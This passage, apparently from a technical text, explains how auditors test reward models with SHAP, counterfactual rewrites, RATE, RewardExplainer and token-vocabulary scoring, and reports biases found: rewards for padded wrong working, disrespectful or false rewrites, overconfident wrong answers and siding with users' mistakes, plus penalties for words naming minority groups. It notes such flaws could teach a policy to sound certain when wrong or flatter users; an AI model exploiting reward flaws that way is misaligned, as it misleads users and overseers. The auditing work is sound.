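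### SHAP values for features

If more layers follow the one with the features, the features' attributions are again estimates. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP in this situation. They used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) rather than a reward model, and the task was film-review sentiment. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict sentiment from the features, and averaged the SHAP values of 116 features over 2,000 sentences. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

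SHAP predicted the size of these effects moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for the neural network. It did not predict their direction, for which the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. SHAP, integrated gradients and a related gradient method agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 for the neural network, so their agreement again did not guarantee a correct result.

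Two aspects of the design make this weak evidence against SHAP. First, SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions changed GPT-2. For the linear classifier the SHAP values are exact, so any mismatch must come from the averaging or from a difference between the classifier and the language model. Second, averaging removes most of the information about direction. As in the earlier loan example, a linear classifier's SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline mean. Averaged over the 2,000 sentences, this distance is the feature's mean in those sentences minus its mean in a baseline of 100 other sentences from the same dataset. Both means estimate the same quantity, so the sign of their difference is largely due to chance. The classifier's weights alone predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.410.

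SHAP values for single sentences indicated the direction of a feature's effect better than the averages did, but their correlations with the effects of removing active features were only 0.144 and 0.094. An auditor who wants to know whether a feature raises or lowers a reward should therefore not average signed SHAP values over a dataset that resembles the baseline. A better approach is to explain each response against its rival and then check the sign by changing the feature.

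Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP distinguished the features affected by the edit from random ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. An auditor who wants to know how a reward model treats apologies should therefore compute the attributions on the response that contains one.

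## Changing the response and scoring it again: audits by counterfactual rewrite

An auditor who suspects that a reward model rewards apologies can write a second version of a response without the apology and score both. The second version is a counterfactual rewrite, a fluent text that changes one property of the original and keeps the rest as far as possible. Michaud and colleagues did much the same with hand-made game screens, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query. Text is hard to rewrite this way because few properties of a response can change without affecting others.

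### One preference pair

Suppose a reward model gives 4.0 to an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and 2.8 to the bare answer "Jacob Zuma". An auditor rewrites the first answer in two ways and scores it again (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the first answer | Score | Lead over "Jacob Zuma" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Advice removed | 2.6 | −0.2 |
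| Wrong president named, advice kept | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Removing the advice flips the preference, but naming the wrong president does not. In this pair, the reward model evidently rewards the advice but not the correctness of the answer.

Whether the preference flips also depends on the other answer's score. If "Jacob Zuma" had scored 2.4, removing the advice would still have lowered the first answer's score by 1.4 points, but that answer would have stayed ahead. An auditor should therefore record the change in points as well as the flips.

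Jiang and colleagues automated this test. For each of their 15 attributes, GPT-4o finds the words in a response that are relevant to the attribute, then rewrites the response around those words. It makes the preferred response worse and the rejected one better, which gives 30 rewrites per pair. They tested three open reward models, which are small by current standards (0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters), on 150 pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of pairs for which at least one rewrite of each response flipped the preference. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o make 15 edits without naming any attributes, and used Polyjuice, an older rewriting program.

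| Dataset | 15 attributes | GPT-4o without attributes | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69% | 22% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 80% | 21% | 13% |
| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% | not tested |

Nearly all of this advantage comes from the rejected responses. On the helpfulness data, the attribute rewrites raised the rejected response above the preferred one in 98% of pairs, compared with 23% for GPT-4o's rewrites without attributes. For the preferred response, the rewrites without attributes reversed the ranking slightly more often (84% against 81%), probably because almost any careless edit makes a good answer worse. A reversal is therefore more informative when it comes from improving the rejected response than from worsening the preferred one.

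High coverage also doesn't mean that most attributes matter. If each of 15 rewrites had an independent 10% chance of causing a flip, at least one would do so in 79% of cases. Each attribute's flip rate is more useful to an auditor. Jiang and colleagues could check whether these rates make sense because only one of their three reward models had learned from the harmlessness data. On that dataset, its preferences flipped most often when a rewrite changed the harmlessness, sensitivity or neutrality of the preferred response, or made it answer a question it had declined. The other two models had a different pattern.

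The rewrites also exposed behaviour that was not apparent from the original pair. When a user wanted to bet on dog fights, the same reward model correctly preferred the response that avoided the question. But it scored this response higher after GPT-4o added disrespectful language or false information. Two newer reward models with 8 billion parameters also favoured some disrespectful rewrites. A count of flips would have missed this, because it treats a change in the unexpected direction the same as no change, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

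### Rewriting twice

Language models rarely change only what they are asked to change. If an auditor has GPT-4o make a sloppy answer more cheerful, it will usually correct the spelling too, and the reward model may react to the spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a second rewrite. GPT-4o makes the answer cheerful, then makes the cheerful version gloomy again, and the auditor compares the scores of the two rewrites, not the original. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the effect of the spelling correction cancels out.

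Let $w_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ be rewrites of $y$ with and without it. Leaving out the prompt, which stays the same, the estimated average effect of the property on the reward is

$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\left[\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big(r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big)-r\big(\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big)+\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big(r\big(\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big)-r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big)\right]$$

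Each bracket is a score with the property minus a score without it. Averaging the two sums separately is also useful, because removing a property from responses that have it may affect the score more or less than adding it to responses that lack it.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a property with no effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, and they added typos only to the reviews that do. These are the scores that FsfairX, an open reward model, gave to two of the reviews and their rewrites:

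| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect by one rewrite | Effect by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

With one rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by a point, but the drop comes entirely from the typos that GPT-4o corrected. In the second review, GPT-4o also changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite kept the "ex-", so both texts being compared contain this accidental change. Over the whole dataset, the one-rewrite estimate got worse as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

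The correction can matter just as much for length, which auditors care about. Reber and colleagues rewrote answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain explanations, to change their length, and published ArmoRM's scores for eight chosen at random. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average, which is a lot for answers that score around 0.1. With two rewrites, it scores higher in five of the eight, and the average difference is only 0.002. Eight answers prove little, but the full results for several leading reward models point in the same direction. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave much larger length effects than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons.

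### When two rewrites are not enough

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This holds for spelling, which GPT-4o corrects either way, but not always for truth. One of their examples lists what a degree in criminal justice enables graduates to do. To make the text negative, GPT-4o wrote that the degree leaves them "unable to" do these things, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. A second rewrite made the text positive again and raised the score to 0.109. RATE attributes the difference of 0.07 to sentiment, but the negative version is also false, which may be why it scored lower.

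Length probably violates this assumption too. A rewriter has to drop facts to shorten an answer, and when it lengthens the answer again, it may add padding instead of restoring them. In one of the eight ELI5 examples, a long answer about baseball and cricket scored 0.140, the shortened version 0.133 and the lengthened version 0.125. RATE would count the drop from 0.133 to 0.125 as a small penalty for length, but lost detail would explain it equally well.

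The second assumption is that the unintended changes shift the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the property. Suppose a reward model gives a point for a confident tone, but only in well-edited text. After two rewrites all the text is well edited, so RATE estimates an effect of one point, even for a dataset of sloppy answers in which a confident tone doesn't raise the score. This may not matter to an auditor, because a policy will normally write well-edited text, but the estimate applies to prose like the rewriter's and not to the original dataset.

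Some properties don't apply to every response. When GPT-4o was told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". An auditor has to read a sample of the rewrites to notice such problems. More precise instructions can prevent some of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which examines biases such as jargon and vagueness in preference models, also uses pairs of rewriting instructions. After the first makes a response vaguer, the second asks for a more specific version of roughly the same length, so that length doesn't change along with vagueness.

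### Letting a language model propose the reasons

Both methods start from a property that someone has named. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model, the explainer, to propose the properties. The explainer is given two responses, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and writes possible reasons in plain language, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." A second language model tests each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. The explainer learns first from examples that GPT-4o wrote, and then from its own proposals, with those that passed both tests marked as preferred.

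He and colleagues evaluated the explainers on 300 new pairs with three reasons for each. For the comparison with contrastive explanations, GPT-4o picked three attributes from the list of Jiang and colleagues. These are the pass rates for FsfairX:

| Source of the reasons | Adding raises score | Removing lowers score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
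| Explainer before learning from the tests | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after learning from the tests | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The last row is for the best explainer, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. On two other reward models, 41% and 45% of the best explainers' reasons passed both tests. Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, and a small model trained with it can outperform a much larger one without it. Still, more than half of the reasons failed at least one test, even though they were plausible enough for a language model to propose.

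Some of these failures may not be evidence about the reward model. Before any rewriting, a language model discards reasons that don't clearly distinguish the two responses. The published rate of 48.44% matches 436 out of all 900 reasons, so the discarded ones probably count as failures. This would put broad attributes such as "clarity" at a disadvantage, since both responses often have them to some degree.

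Passing is also a fairly weak result, because only the direction of the change counts and not its size. A reason with no real effect would pass both tests a quarter of the time if each rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower the score. Requiring both does give some protection against the problem that RATE addresses, though. Suppose a behaviour is worth $e$ points and rewriting always adds $t$ points by tidying the text. The two changes in score are then

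$$\Delta_{\text{add}}=e+t,\qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}}=-e+t$$

When $t$ is positive, a reason passes both tests only if $e$ is larger than $t$. The auditor can also calculate the effect $e$, which equals half the difference between the two changes, $(\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{remove}})/2$.

This doesn't help if only one of the rewrites contains an unintended change. In one example, the user asks why waves are always on land, and the proposed reason one response is better is that it invites the user to say which kind of wave they mean. Removing this invitation lowered the score by 0.31, but adding it to the other response raised that response's score by 2.47. The rewriter had replaced an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon with the invitation, and removing the question may have caused most of the gain.

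The method can still find real flaws. In one pair, a user asks for the solution of $2v-24+26=0$, which is $v=-1$. One response gives only the answer 4. The other reaches 24 through numbered steps, with a mistake in the first step. RM-Mistral-7B, another open reward model, scored the short response 2.4 and the long one 4.8. Adding step-by-step working to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing the working from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model evidently rewards the appearance of working even when the working is wrong.

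To look for such flaws systematically, He and colleagues took pairs where the reward model disagreed with people and kept only the reasons that passed both tests. This left six for RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, formal wording and repetition of the user's own details. They then wrote new preference pairs in which the worse response has one of these cues, and retrained each reward model on a mix of these and ordinary pairs. FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8% on a test of resistance to such cues. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so less than half of the gain came from the new pairs.

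The baselines did not include SHAP or LIME, so we can't tell from the results whether an auditor who turned an attribution's highest-ranked words into reasons would have found more or fewer reasons that pass.

### What direct tests find in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The fifth was an older DeBERTa model, the same one that favoured disrespect in the dog-fight example. The researchers used questions with known answers, so it was clear which response should score higher.

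The length test used correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. A language model made the correct ones more verbose, which increased their average length from 171 to 477 words. The overconfidence test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. The sycophancy test changed the prompt instead of the response, by having the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model had got right without the suggestion. It measured how often the wrong answer then got the higher score.

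| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when correct answer hedges | Sides with user's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
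| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the well-known bias toward longer responses. It can't tell correct short solutions from incorrect ones, but it usually prefers the correct solution when that solution has been lengthened. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and the AllenAI model's accuracy drops almost to chance when the correct answer is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they removed the preference for length from the training data. An auditor who tested only for a preference for longer responses would have passed all four newer models.

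These figures come from a single rewrite, so they may include side effects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the verbose solutions, and it could have added mistakes or tedious repetition that a good reward model should penalise. Having the model shorten the verbose solutions again, as in RATE, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of these flaws. The hedging test is less prone to side effects because the only change is a fixed phrase at the start.

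Hedging lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The reward models also usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, which would teach a policy to sound certain when it is wrong. But one set of questions is not enough to establish even the direction of a bias. The AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 5.6% of the time on the mathematics problems, but 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions.

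An auditor can use the same tests to check a repair. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with verbosity from the AllenAI model's internal activity, its accuracy on verbose correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on short ones hardly changed. A similar operation for sycophancy failed because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

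### Scoring every possible one-token answer

A rewriter isn't always necessary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Because the search covered the whole vocabulary, nobody had to propose a cue.

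Christian and colleagues did this with ten reward models and got quite different rankings. One small model preferred "LOVE" and "wonder" and scored slurs and words for violence lowest. Another model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and put mostly code fragments at the bottom, but it also ranked "homosexuals" second from last. They suggest that words for minority groups appear mainly in the rejected responses of safety data, so the models learn to penalise the words themselves.

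A low score on this question would be weak evidence alone, since few nouns are good answers to it, but two further results strengthen the case. The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever and searched for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens. "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both questions, so at least for this word the low scores don't depend on whether the question is positive or negative. They also compared the reward models with visitors to a website who chose which of two Wikipedia subjects they ranked higher. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among more than 7,000 subjects for the visitors and 6,591st on average for the models. The visitors are not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question, but the gap is very large.

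More common English words also tended to get higher scores. With sentiment held constant, this association was statistically significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". An auditor would have been unlikely to think of testing for word frequency, and a chart for a single response couldn't have revealed the pattern.

The search doesn't extend to longer answers, because two tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 already make about 16 billion combinations. For these, Christian and colleagues used a method that uses the gradient to find promising token replacements and keeps those that improve the score. For the small Gemma model, it produced "LIFE" with two asterisks in front and a full stop after it, which scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for "LOVE" alone. Two asterisks usually mark bold text, so the higher score may be a reward for formatting. But many of the strings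 the method found are ungrammatical, and a policy that has to stay close to a reference model might never write them. Christian and colleagues also say it is unclear how their findings carry over to the trained policy.

### Cost, access and blind spots

Direct tests need no more access to the reward model than LIME does, and often far fewer scores:

| Method | Access needed | Work per response |
|---|---|---|
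| Plain gradient | Model weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| LIME, as in the planted-word tests | Scores | 3,000 scores |
| One property, rewritten twice | Scores and a rewriter | 2 rewrites, 2 scores |
| Fifteen attributes, rewritten once | Scores and a rewriter | 15 rewrites, 15 scores |
| Every one-token answer | Scores | 128,000 to 256,000 scores per prompt |

Rewriting used to be the expensive part of such an audit. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews. At that price, testing 15 properties on 1,000 responses of similar length would cost $36. A few hundred responses are often enough. If the effect of a property varies between responses with a standard deviation of one point, the average effect over 400 responses has a standard error of 0.05 points.

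Rewrites handle length and tone better than attributions to single words do, but they can test only hypotheses that someone has already proposed. A language model can generate a wider range of hypotheses, but they will tend to be ones that language models and people would rate as plausible. The explainer of He and colleagues learned its first reasons from GPT-4o and is given only the differences within one pair, so it would probably not identify a reward model's sensitivity to one rare name or to word frequency. A method that examines every word equally avoids this bias, though it has other faults.

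The rewriter also has its own style, which may raise or lower the reward. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response was of each of ten language models compared with the others, and found weak correlations with the reward. These averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. In a test with one rewrite, an effect of the rewriter's style would look like an effect of the property. Rewriting twice removes this error, unless the style is stronger in one direction than in the other. For example, a language model trained to be friendly may write cheerful text fluently and gloomy text awkwardly, so the reward model would appear to reward cheerfulness. An auditor can check for this by repeating the test with a rewriter from a different developer and with a few dozen rewrites by people.
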